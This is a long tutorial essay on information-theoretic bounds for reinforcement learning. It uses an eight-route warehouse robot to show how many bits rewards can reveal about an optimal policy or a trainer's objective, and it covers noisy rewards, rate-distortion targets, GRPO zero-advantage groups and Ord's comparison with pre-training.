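# How quickly rewards reveal an optimal policy: information-theoretic bounds and what they say about a trainer's objective

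## The question and the tools for answering it

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the learner, by reward. The learner attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the attempt into a number, and the training method makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trainer is the people or organisation who decide what earns a high number. An episode is one complete attempt, ending with one or more rewards. We can use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and its reduction, to measure how much a learner can find out from these rewards.

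The count matters in practice when someone has trained a system on a known number of rewarded episodes, a few hundred or a few million, and wants to know how much the learner can have found out from them. The learner could find out which behaviour earns the most reward. It is harder to find out what the trainer wanted, here called the objective and written θ. The behaviour that earns the most may not be what the trainer wanted, because the learner observes only rewards and never the objective itself. The rewards come from a reward rule, which is a procedure (a test suite, a sensor, a person with a checklist) that turns what happened in an episode into a number and may express the objective only in part.

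### Eight routes through a warehouse

We can illustrate most of the definitions with a warehouse robot that can take a parcel along any of eight fixed routes, exactly one of which ends at the right shelf. A sensor on the shelf gives a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Here each route is a candidate policy, numbered 1 to 8. The optimal one earns 1 per episode and the others earn 0.

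The robot makes one choice in each episode and sees the reward for that choice only. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) explains that this kind of problem is called a bandit, after an old word for a slot machine, where the player pulls an arm and sees what that arm pays. Because there is only one choice per episode, the optimal policy is the optimal action, written A*.

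Before the first episode the learner has no reason to favour any route, so its prior, meaning the probabilities it holds before seeing rewards, gives each policy 1/8. Suppose it tries policy 1 and gets 0. It then uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities, multiplying each policy's prior probability by the chance of seeing that reward if that policy were the best one, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Policy 1 drops to zero and each of the other seven rises to 1/7. These revised probabilities, called the posterior, become the prior for the next episode. Had the reward been 1, the posterior would have given policy 1 a probability of 1, and the learner would have known which route is best.

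Regret is the reward a learner loses by not acting optimally from the start. Over 100 episodes, the optimal policy earns 100. A learner that tries the routes in order and stays with the first one that gives a reward loses nothing if policy 1 is the best and 7 if policy 8 is. Bayesian regret averages these losses over the prior, which gives (0 + 1 + … + 7)/8 = 3.5. A learner that picks a route at random in every episode and ignores earlier results earns 12.5 on average, so its Bayesian regret is 87.5.

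When rewards are random, the average also runs over the outcomes and any randomness in the learner's choices. Russo and Van Roy (2014) use this definition in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*. Because Bayesian regret is an average, a value of 3.5 is compatible with a loss of 7 in the case at hand, and if the prior was badly wrong, the figure may describe nothing that happens in the warehouse.

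### Counting in bits

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a probability distribution. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

where the sum runs over all the values X can take. With eight equally likely policies and logarithms to base 2, each term contributes 1/8 × 3, and the total is 3 bits. That is also the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find one item among eight by halving the field each time. Equal probabilities give the largest entropy that eight candidates can have. If the learner began with a probability of 1/2 on policy 1 and spread the other half evenly over the remaining seven, the entropy would be 2.40 bits.

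The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) used base 2 for bits and base e for natural units, now called nats, which are convenient for work with derivatives and integrals. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the robot's 3 bits are about 2.08 nats.

Shannon's measure of information ignores the meaning of messages, which he considered irrelevant to the engineering problem. Lu and colleagues quote Howard's 1966 remark that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either event carries the same information. A number of bits is therefore of little use without saying what the bits are about, which in the example is A*.

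Mutual information is the expected fall in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. When the robot first tries policy 1, the reward is 1 with probability 1/8, and no uncertainty remains. With probability 7/8 the reward is 0, which leaves seven equally likely candidates, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The conditional entropy is therefore 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the first reward gives 0.54 bits of information about the best policy.

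Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), which is easier to compute here. This is the uncertainty about the reward minus the uncertainty that would remain if one already knew the best policy. In this warehouse none would remain, so the mutual information is the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in eight, again 0.54 bits.

Mutual information can also be zero even when an agent keeps receiving rewards. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a gambler with two coins and two possible states of the world, a case small enough that they can compute the best strategy numerically and compare other strategies with it. In one version, one of the coins is fair in both states. A gambler who keeps playing the fair coin wins half the time but learns nothing about which state holds. So the information in a training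 log's rewards depends on which actions earned them, not just on how many there are.

#### Adding episodes together

For more than one episode the tool is the chain rule, which splits the information in a series of observations into what each one adds to those before it. For two rewards R₁ and R₂ it reads

I(A*; R₁, R₂) = I(A*; R₁) + I(A*; R₂ | R₁).

The robot tries policy 1 and then, if that fails, policy 2. The first reward provides 0.54 bits of information. If the first trial succeeds, the second reward adds nothing. If it fails, seven candidates remain, and trying one of them provides 0.59 bits. Since failure has probability 7/8, the second reward adds 7/8 × 0.59 = 0.52 bits on average, for a total of 1.06 bits.

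One can check this without the chain rule. After two episodes the learner knows whether the best policy is 1 (probability 1/8), 2 (probability 1/8) or neither (probability 6/8), and the entropy of those three outcomes is also 1.06 bits. The total information gained reaches exactly 3 bits after seven episodes, since seven failures leave only policy 8. It cannot rise further because the learner started with only 3 bits of uncertainty.

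#### Processing a signal

By the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot add information about its source. In symbols, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Suppose the trainer shows the robot only the sum of its first two rewards, from trials of policies 1 and 2. The sum is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so it provides 0.81 bits, compared with 1.06 for the two rewards separately. The sum provides a quarter of a bit less because it is 1 a quarter of the time, and the learner then needs one more bit to tell which of the two policies earned the reward.

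Random processing obeys the same rule. If the sensor misreads one episode in ten, at random and independently each time, it sometimes rewards a lost parcel or ignores a delivered one, and the information from the first reward falls from 0.54 bits to 0.25. A reward of 1 for policy 1 no longer proves that policy 1 is optimal. It raises that policy's probability to 9/16 and leaves each of the others at 1/16, which reduces the entropy to 2.22 bits. If a second trial of policy 1 then gives 0, the two readings cancel, every policy returns to 1/8, and the entropy returns to 3 bits. A single observation can therefore increase uncertainty, but mutual information is never negative because it is the average reduction in entropy over all possible observations.

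The inequality applies only when the processed signal has no other access to the source. This condition is important for the trainer's question because a learner may get information from outside the rewards. For example, a written instruction pinned to the robot's charging station can reveal the right route at once, and a measure of the information in the rewards would not include it. When the condition holds, anything a training method computes from the rewards, including the learner's final policy, contains no more information about A* than the rewards did.

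It also applies to the objective. The trainer may want parcels on that shelf because customers collect them there, or only because the loading bay must be clear by noon. The trainer could put the same sensor on the same shelf for either reason. If the rewards depend on θ only through which route earns the reward, they contain at most 3 bits of information about θ, however many episodes the robot runs, and none of that information helps distinguish the two reasons.

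### From Thompson's rule to regret bounds

The research behind these calculations began in 1933, when Thompson proposed choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is optimal. This rule is now called Thompson sampling. In the warehouse with the accurate sensor, it never repeats a route that has failed, and its Bayesian regret is 3.5, the same as for trying the routes in order.

Academic researchers largely ignored Thompson sampling until experiments in 2010 and 2011 showed it beating the best methods of the day. Guarantees followed, but most regret bounds of the time, for any algorithm, depended only on the kind of problem, not on how much the learner already knew. Russo and Van Roy tied the regret of Thompson sampling to the entropy of A*, using a quantity they named the information ratio, so that a learner with less to find out gets a smaller bound. The warehouse shows the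 same tendency, since a learner with the uneven prior of 2.40 bits that tries its favourite route first has a Bayesian regret of 2 rather than 3.5.

In a later tutorial, Lu and colleagues extended the analysis to problems where actions have delayed effects and to learners that aim for less than the optimal policy. Researchers are still working on the simple cases, as the primer by Hirling and colleagues shows.

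### What three kinds of bound can show

These tools yield three kinds of bound, which are easy to confuse because all of them can start from the same 3 bits.

- A ceiling on information received can show that the rewards were too few or too coarse for a learner to have identified something from them alone, but it cannot show that the learner took in what was available.
- An upper bound on regret can show that a particular way of learning loses no more than a certain amount of reward on average, but it cannot show that other learners must lose as much, or that this one ever identifies the best policy.
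- A lower bound on the episodes needed can show that no learner, however clever, reaches a given standard with fewer, but it cannot show that this many will be enough.

The robot example shows all of these on a small scale. A reward of either 0 or 1 carries at most 1 bit, so two episodes give at most 2 bits, which cannot always settle a 3-bit question. The regret is 3.5 for a sensible search and 87.5 for random choice, which shows that an upper bound holds only for the learner it describes. It can also be hard to measure how far an upper bound is from the lowest regret any learner could achieve. Russo and Van Roy could compare their bounds with known lower bounds on regret for several families of problem, but in 2014 they knew of no general lower bound that took the prior into account.

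Finding the best policy takes 3 bits, and each episode gives at most 1 bit, so any learner needs at least three episodes to be sure of it. Three would be enough if the robot could test four routes at once, then two, then one. But it can test only one route per episode, and Lu and colleagues note that when only one action gives a reward and the rest give zero, a learner can do no better than try them all. With eight routes, the robot needs seven episodes to be sure of finding the best one, since it can identify the last by elimination.

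## State what is to be learned and what the learner already believes

The robot's 3 bits measure its uncertainty about which of eight routes is best. Other questions about the same warehouse have different amounts of uncertainty, and every bound starts from one of these amounts. Calculating a bound therefore requires first choosing a target, which is the quantity the learner is to find out, and a prior over it.

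### Four targets in one warehouse

Suppose one of the eight warehouse routes still ends at the right shelf and earns 1, but each of the other seven now earns either 0.5 or 0. A route earns 0.5 if it ends at a neighbouring shelf, because a worker can carry the parcel over, and 0 if it ends somewhere useless. The learner believes these two cases are equally likely for each of the seven routes, independently of the others. It also believes the trainer wants parcels on the shelf either to help customers or to clear the loading bay, with equal probability.

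| Target | What the learner has to find out | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole objective | What every route earns, and the trainer's reason | 11 |
| The reward rule | What every route earns | 10 |
| The exact optimal policy | Which route earns 1 | 3 |
| A policy within 0.5 of optimal | The first route, in numerical order, that earns at least 0.5 | 1.72 |

There are 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 possible sets of rewards, so identifying one takes 10 bits, and the reason adds one more bit. The last target takes the fewest bits because its probabilities are uneven. Route 1 is good enough with probability 0.56, and the learner needs to look beyond route 3 less than 8% of the time.

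The optimal policy can never have more entropy than the objective. In this warehouse the objective fixes the rewards and the rewards fix the best route, so A* is a function of θ. Anyone who knows θ therefore knows A* as well, and the uncertainty about the pair is just H(θ). By the chain rule the same uncertainty equals H(A*) + H(θ | A*), which gives

H(A*) = H(θ) − H(θ | A*).

The last term is never negative, so H(A*) ≤ H(θ). In this example, the equation is 3 = 11 − 8. The robot can deliver every parcel correctly without the remaining 8 bits, seven of which concern the rewards of the other routes and one of which concerns the trainer's reason.

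Ties can make the entropy of A* overstate what there is to learn. If all eight routes led to the right shelf and the learner chose its A* among them at random, A* would have 3 bits of entropy although there was nothing to find out. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) avoids this by using the mutual information between A* and the environment, meaning everything unknown about the problem, which excludes the randomness in the learner's choice.

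### Counting policies

If each of n policies is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log₂ n bits, so 1,024 policies require 10 bits. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of situations, called states, in which a policy must choose an action. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Identifying the best of these takes 20 bits, or 2 per state, if knowing the best action in one state doesn't help predict the best action in another. If the learner already knew that the same action was best in every state, it would need only 2 bits.

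Prior knowledge can shrink the count far more than this. Ten equally likely actions need 3.32 bits. If the learner puts 99% of its probability on one action and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine, the entropy is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂ 900 ≈ 0.11 bits.

This is an average over very different cases. Usually the favourite is right and there is almost nothing to learn. One time in a hundred it is wrong, and the learner had then given the best action a probability of only 1/900, which corresponds to 9.8 bits.

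It is not always clear whose beliefs the prior describes. Lu and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty of the learner's designer. A neural network does not come with a probability for each policy, so an analyst who wants a number has to assume a prior and justify it.

The exact optimal policy is often unnecessary, but it remains a common target. For example, *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound that depends on the entropy of the optimal policy.

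### The price of a margin

How many bits does a learner need if it may fall short of the optimum by a stated amount? Write Ã for the action it aims at and D for the margin. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = min I(Ã; θ), taken over all Ã with an expected regret of at most D in one episode.

The term "rate-distortion" comes from Shannon's theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the number of bits sent and the distortion is the error one accepts. In *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017) replaced the entropy of A* with the rate-distortion function in their analysis of bandits.

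We can calculate it for the original warehouse, where a wrong route earns nothing. Suppose the trainer accepts one lost parcel in eight, so D = 1/8. The learner could ignore route 8, aiming for the best route if it is among the first seven and for route 7 otherwise. This target has 2.75 bits of entropy. A better target equals the best route with probability 7/8 and each wrong route with probability 1/56. Someone who knew this Ã would still have 0.89 bits of uncertainty about A*, so it takes only 3 − 0.89 = 2.11 bits, and no other target with the same expected regret takes fewer.

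*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) gives the general form of the best target and calls the same kind of quantity a "rate-regret function". Each action's weight is its overall frequency times exp(−β × regret), where β sets how heavily regret counts against information. With β = 3.9, the formula gives the probabilities of 7/8 and 1/56 above.

R(D) falls from 3 bits to 0 as D rises from 0 to 7/8, because a learner that knows nothing and guesses loses 7/8 of a parcel on average. The fall is steepest at small margins. Raising the margin from 0 to 1/8 lowers R(D) by 0.89 bits, while raising it from 3/4 to 7/8 lowers it by only 0.08. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, any action qualifies at a margin of 1, so the learner needs no information. A claim that a policy takes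 few bits to learn is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the margin.

### Why exact targets can need infinitely many bits

Stating a continuous quantity exactly takes infinitely many decimal digits, at about 3.3 bits each, so the entropy of a continuous environment is typically infinite, as Lu and colleagues point out. The entropy of the optimal action, A*, can also grow without limit. Russo and colleagues consider n actions spread evenly over a sphere, where the best action is the one that points closest to an unknown direction θ. The entropy of A* is log₂ n, so each doubling of the number of actions adds a bit, even though neighbouring actions earn almost the same reward once n is large.

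A learner in this position can aim for what *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (Dong and Van Roy, 2018) calls a "blurry" version of θ. The paper studies problems in which d numbers describe each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ. It divides the possible values of θ into cells, so that mistaking one value for another in the same cell lowers the expected reward by at most ε. The learner then has to find only the right cell. According to the paper, (1/ε + 1)ᵈ cells are enough, so the learner needs at most d log₂(1 + 1/ε) bits of information to identify the right one.

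With 20 dimensions and a margin of 1% of the range of rewards, this comes to 20 × log₂ 101, or about 133 bits, which is enough to specify the settings of 20 dials with 101 positions each. A margin ten times smaller adds about 66 bits, and the total becomes infinite only when the margin reaches zero.

The 133 bits are an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. A learner with a million actions needs at most 20 bits to identify the best one, however many dimensions there are. The 133-bit bound is tighter only when there are more than about 10⁴⁰ actions. If the learner can choose any direction on the sphere, an error of 11 degrees lowers the reward by only about 1% of its range, so the learner can know θ much less precisely than the dials imply. The bound is still a great improvement on an infinite one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (Gouverneur,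 Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the argument to continuous sets of actions, including cases where the reward changes only gradually between nearby actions.

### Settling for a good action

Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, argue for it with a bandit that has K actions, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After t trials, the chance of having tried the best action is at most t/K, so with a million actions, a thousand trials give at most a one in a thousand chance. But about one action in a hundred earns 0.99 or more, and a learner that tries actions in order finds one after about 100 trials.

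The bits show the same contrast. The exact optimum takes log₂ K bits, which is 20 for a million actions and 30 for a billion. If the target is instead the first action within ε of the optimum, then for large K the count approaches

−[(1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) + ε log₂ ε]/ε,

which is about 8.1 bits for ε = 0.01 however many actions there are.

Thompson sampling does badly here. If the supply of actions is endless, some untried action is always better than the best one found so far, so Thompson sampling never repeats an action and its reward stays at 0.5 on average. Russo and colleagues compared it with a satisficing version on four problems with 250 actions each, three of which had noisy rewards. The satisficing version's regret per episode fell faster early on in all four. They had designed the problems so that good actions were much easier to find than the best one, so the experiments illustrate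 the advantage without showing how common it is. Satisficing would have no advantage in the original warehouse, because no wrong route there is nearly right.

Someone also has to choose the satisficing action, and a choice made by hand may waste bits, as forgetting about route 8 did. Arumugam and Van Roy's learner works out its own target in each episode instead. It minimises

I(Ã; environment) + β × (expected squared shortfall in reward)

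with a standard method called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the designer sets only β. A very large β brings back the exact optimum. This seems to me the more attractive approach where one can afford it, because the target adapts as the learner's beliefs change. But each step of the algorithm runs over every environment the learner considers possible and every action, which would be hopeless for a large problem without some approximation.

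### Keeping only what affects value

Besides a good action, a learner that plans several steps ahead may need to learn a model, meaning a description of each action's effects and reward in each state. An exact model can be large. With 10 states and 4 actions, it contains 400 numbers, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has 9 free probabilities for the next state and one reward.

In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy have the learner aim for a compressed model that preserves value, the reward it can expect from a state onwards. They measure the loss from compression as the largest squared error in the value calculations the learner will use the model for. If the model has to be right for every policy and every possible set of values, only the true model is good enough. A model that has to be right for fewer policies and values needs fewer bits.

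In a variant, the compressed model must preserve only the optimal values, which are the rewards expected from taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. When the margin is zero, the best compressed model depends on the true model only through these values, so by the data-processing inequality it contains no more information about the true model than the values do. For episodes of five steps, our example has 200 optimal values, half as many numbers as the full model.

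Arumugam and Van Roy also describe a learner that faces N problems at once, where the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n. If N is 1,000, a model of the first 100 leaves out 90% of the problems but at most 31% of the largest possible total reward. The learner need not know in advance which parts matter most, because the compression identifies them. One can also fix the number of bits the learner can hold and look for the best model of that size. But Arumugam and Van Roy do not settle how to do this in large problems, and their regret guarantee assumes a limit on the information ratio that they do not prove.

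### Errors in the target and the prior

It is easy to count bits for the wrong target. Adding something to the objective that cannot change the best action, such as the trainer's preferred colour for the robot, tests whether a count is for the policy. If the count goes up, it is not, and it will overstate how much the learner has to find out before it can act well. The opposite error is to assume that the 3 bits for the route were all that was unknown, and to conclude that a robot that has found the route also knows why the trainer wanted it. A count for the exact optimum can be recognised in a different way, because it grows when someone adds near-copies of existing actions.

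Designers can build the first error into the learner. Lu and colleagues cite the "noisy TV" study of 2019, in which complex but irrelevant patterns drew a curious agent's attention and made it much harder for the agent to learn anything useful. Such an agent may gather many bits of information without learning how to earn a reward.

A uniform prior is wrong for a learner that already knows a lot. Russo and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that meets a new user after serving many others, so it already knows which products are popular and which tastes go together. If it is 99% sure which of ten products is best, a uniform prior overstates its uncertainty, measured as entropy, about thirtyfold. Equal probabilities give the largest possible entropy, so an upper bound on regret that uses them is still true but looser than necessary. A lower bound on the number of episodes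 can be false, because it counts information the learner had from the start as information it must still learn. Good performance in the first episodes, before the rewards could have taught the learner much, is a reason to suspect this error.

The worst prior is one that rules out the truth. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so a policy that starts at zero stays there whatever the rewards. Suppose the robot's prior leaves out route 8 and treats the other seven as equally likely. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 2.81, so the problem looks easier. If route 8 is the right one, an accurate sensor reveals the error after seven failures, when no candidate is left. With the sensor that misreads one episode in ten, the error can last for ever because false rewards keep the wrong routes plausible. The robot then receives a reward in one episode out of ten instead of nine.

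Russo and Van Roy describe a subtler case, in which a website chooses among a huge number of advertisements using a model that assumes only general features matter, such as the type of product or a celebrity's picture. The model treats whatever is peculiar to a single advertisement as random noise. Thompson sampling can then settle on poor advertisements, because the model leaves out the differences that would reveal better ones. The regret guarantee in *BFTS* (2026), which applies Thompson sampling to a model built from many decision trees, likewise assumes that the true rewards come from the prior, and the paper warns that the method may explore too little when they do not.

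A persistent gap between the rewards a learner expects and those it gets is a sign of this error. A learner can guard against it by leaving a little probability for neglected possibilities. If the robot gives route 8 a probability of 1%, the entropy rises by only 0.05 bits, and the robot can then use the rewards to correct its mistake.

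## Find the most that one episode's reward can tell

After choosing a target and a prior, one can calculate how much a single episode can reduce the learner's uncertainty. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information, and many episodes provide much less. The derivation uses the chain rule and one condition that is easy to overlook.

### Separating the attempt from its reward

Let τ be the trajectory, meaning everything the learner does and observes during the episode apart from the reward R. For the robot, τ is the route it drove and whatever its camera recorded on the way. For a language model, it is the problem, the model's reasoning and answer, and the output of any tools it ran. The chain rule splits the information that the episode gives about the objective θ into two parts:

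I(θ; τ, R) = I(θ; τ) + I(θ; R | τ).

Both parts treat the results of earlier episodes as already known. The first part is what someone could learn about the objective by watching the attempt without seeing the reward, and it is often zero. The learner chose its actions using what it already knew and perhaps some random numbers, so the actions add no information about θ. If the environment also responds the same way whatever the trainer wants, the whole trajectory is independent of θ, and I(θ; τ) = 0.

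The second part is what the reward adds:

I(θ; R | τ) = H(R | τ) − H(R | θ, τ).

H(R | τ) is the learner's uncertainty about the reward once the attempt is over. H(R | θ, τ) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who also knew the objective, which comes from noise and from any quirks of the reward rule that have nothing to do with θ. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out can only raise the total. Knowing the attempt cannot increase the average uncertainty about the reward either, which gives

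I(θ; τ, R) ≤ H(R | τ) ≤ H(R).

A reward with two possible values has at most 1 bit of entropy, and one with m possible values has at most log₂ m bits. The reward can't reveal more than this about θ, or about the optimal policy A*, which is a function of θ.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. A model that attempts a problem k times produces a lot of new text, but without the rewards, the text contains no information that helps the model improve at the task. If each reward is pass or fail, the rewards provide at most k bits of relevant information per problem.

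H(R | τ) can be much smaller than H(R). Suppose the robot already knows that route 1 is right and route 2 is wrong, and tosses a coin to choose between them. Its reward has 1 bit of entropy before the toss, which is the maximum, but the robot can predict the reward once the coin has landed, so the reward teaches it nothing. The same may be true of a language model that passes half the time because it makes careless mistakes, if it could have found them by checking its work.

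The condition fails whenever something the learner observes during the episode depends on the objective. A coding agent that can run the trainer's tests sees which ones fail, and a log of 20 tests can contain up to 20 bits before the final reward arrives. The wording of a problem may also reveal what the trainer cares about. A pass/fail reward still adds at most 1 bit, but the learner can get more than that from the whole episode.

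### Why rare successes teach little on average

If the learner passes with probability p, the entropy of a pass/fail reward is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is zero only at p = 0.5. The entropy therefore peaks at 1 bit when passing and failing are equally likely, and it is the same at a pass rate of 90% as at 10%.

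| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per episode | Average if 10% of rewards are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 0.0025 |

The bottom row corresponds to a warehouse with 1,000 equally likely routes. A learner that finds the right route on the first try gains about 10 bits, but this happens only one time in a thousand, and a failure rules out just one route, so the average is 0.011 bits. Most of that average comes from the success. A thousand separate episodes at this pass rate give at most 11.4 bits on average, about 10 of them from the one expected pass.

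The p in the formula is the learner's own probability of passing, given what it knows. The pass rate in a training log is a reasonable substitute if the learner's expectations are about right, but a log often averages over many different problems. Suppose the learner passes half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and knows which are which. The log shows a pass rate of 50%, but each reward carries at most 0.47 bits. If the learner always passes one half and always fails the other, the log still shows 50%, but the rewards carry no information. Averaging the pass rates before applying the formula never understates the information, so the result is still a valid upper bound, though sometimes a very loose one.

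### Noisy rewards

The last column of the table is for a reward rule that gets one episode in ten wrong at random, like the robot's faulty sensor. Someone who knew the objective perfectly would still have h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the reward. The reward has at most 1 bit of entropy, so it can carry at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the objective.

Noise removes a larger share of the information when successes are rare. It removes about half at a pass rate of 50% and more than two thirds at 1%. On average, 1,000 episodes at a pass rate of 1% contain ten true successes and 990 failures. The rule rewards nine of the successes and 99 of the failures, so eleven out of twelve rewards are false.

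With a perfect rule, the reward carries 0.081 bits. If the rule misses one success in ten but never rewards a failure, the reward still carries 0.069 bits. If the rule catches every success but also rewards one failure in ten, the reward carries only 0.033 bits. So when a task is hard, a trainer who wants informative rewards should worry more about false passes than about missed successes.

A test suite that always accepts one particular wrong answer makes a systematic error, which differs from noise because the verdict is the same every time. That verdict can carry a full bit of information about the reward rule while misleading the learner about the objective.

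Real-valued rewards seem to offer much more room, since a computer may store each one in 32 bits. Suppose the reward is an expected score plus Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind, with variance N. Let S be the variance of the expected score over all the objectives that the learner still considers possible, given the attempt it has just made. The reward then has variance S + N. For a given variance, the Gaussian distribution has the largest entropy, which is half the logarithm of 2πe times the variance. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

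I(θ; R | τ) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe(S + N)) − ½ log₂(2πeN) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N).

The ratio S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Shannon derived the same formula in 1948 for a noisy communication channel with limited power.

For example, a grader marks essays out of 100. The learner's uncertainty about the mark its essay deserves has a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated marks for the same essay also have a standard deviation of 10. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1, so a mark carries at most half a bit, less than the one bit carried by a reliable pass/fail verdict when half of essays pass. Averaging four independent marks would raise the ratio to 4 and the maximum to 1.16 bits. For a mark to carry 32 bits, the noise would have to be about four billion times smaller than the learner's uncertainty.

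When a score has no noise, the number of values it can take sets the limit instead. The number of tests passed out of 20 can take 21 values, so it carries at most 4.4 bits.

### What comparison within a group discards

These ceilings apply to an ideal learner that uses everything it sees, but training algorithms use less of it. Many language-model developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. In a group of 16 attempts with one pass, the pass has an advantage of 15/16 and each fail has an advantage of −1/16.

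If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. *ExTra* (2026) proves this for the standard version of the method. Any remaining update comes from an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and this penalty does not depend on the rewards.

The probability that a group of g attempts gets identical rewards is

pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ.

The chance that all 16 episodes in a group get the same reward, and so provide no gradient, is about 3 in 100,000 at a pass rate of 50%, 19% at 10%, 85% at 1% and 98% at 0.1%. More than half of the groups provide no gradient once the pass rate falls below 4.2%, or below 8.3% for groups of eight. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training, which left the policy "effectively frozen".

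With 100 equally likely routes, a robot that used Bayes' theorem would learn 0.25 bits from 16 failures that ruled out 16 of the routes. A robot trained with GRPO would be just as likely to try those 16 routes again in the next group. Anyone who noticed that the weights had not changed could infer that the attempts had all passed or all failed, but the learner keeps no record of this, and its behaviour stays the same.

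*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes some of the remedies developers have tried. DAPO replaces uniform groups with new ones. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 108 attempts on average to get one usable group of 16. GRESO saves computing by skipping problems it predicts will give no update, but it gets no information from them. RL-ZVP gives the attempts in a uniform group non-zero advantages based on how uncertain the model was about each piece of text it produced. That uncertainty comes from the learner, so it adds no information about the objective. Such a method can recover at most whether the whole group passed or failed.

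Zhu and colleagues tried to change the pass rate. They trained four language models with eight attempts per problem and discarded the uniform groups. Ordinary training kept only 40% to 52% of groups. They then added a method that restarts the model partway through one of its own earlier attempts. The model continued from a successful attempt on problems it mostly failed, and from a failed attempt on problems it mostly passed. This raised the share of groups kept to between 57% and 63%, and one model matched ordinary training's best score after 170 steps instead of 300. All four models learned faster, but the comparison doesn't show how much results would vary between repeated training runs.

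The argument for a 50% pass rate is about the signal available during training. It does not imply that every problem should stay at that difficulty, and a finished model should pass more often.

### Ord and Patel on rewards and next-token prediction

Before a language model learns from rewards, its developers usually pre-train it, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that training on rewards gives the model far less to learn from than pre-training does for the same amount of computing.

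Pre-training provides the correct token after every prediction. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, and a model that predicts from these frequencies has only about 11 bits left to learn from each token. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text, which leaves about 3 bits. As a check, Ord estimated that GPT-4 had room in its weights for about 3 bits per token of training data. The agreement is weak evidence, because a model may not fill its capacity with what it learned from the text.

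Reward training on long problems gives at most 1 bit at the end of each episode. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for the reasoning of the first models trained this way, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. These figures are lower than 3 bits per token by factors of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord summarizes the difference more cautiously, as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a factor of about 1,000 for episodes of a few thousand tokens.

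This comparison assumes a 50% pass rate, which favors reward training, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) credits the standard version of the argument to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel emphasized the pass rate more, arguing that pre-training first has to make the model good enough to succeed fairly often, because rewards carry so little information before that.

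The information gained per unit of computing is the rewards per unit of computing times the bits per reward, and a long, difficult task lowers both. At a pass rate of 1%, an episode of a million tokens gives at most 0.081 bits rather than 1.

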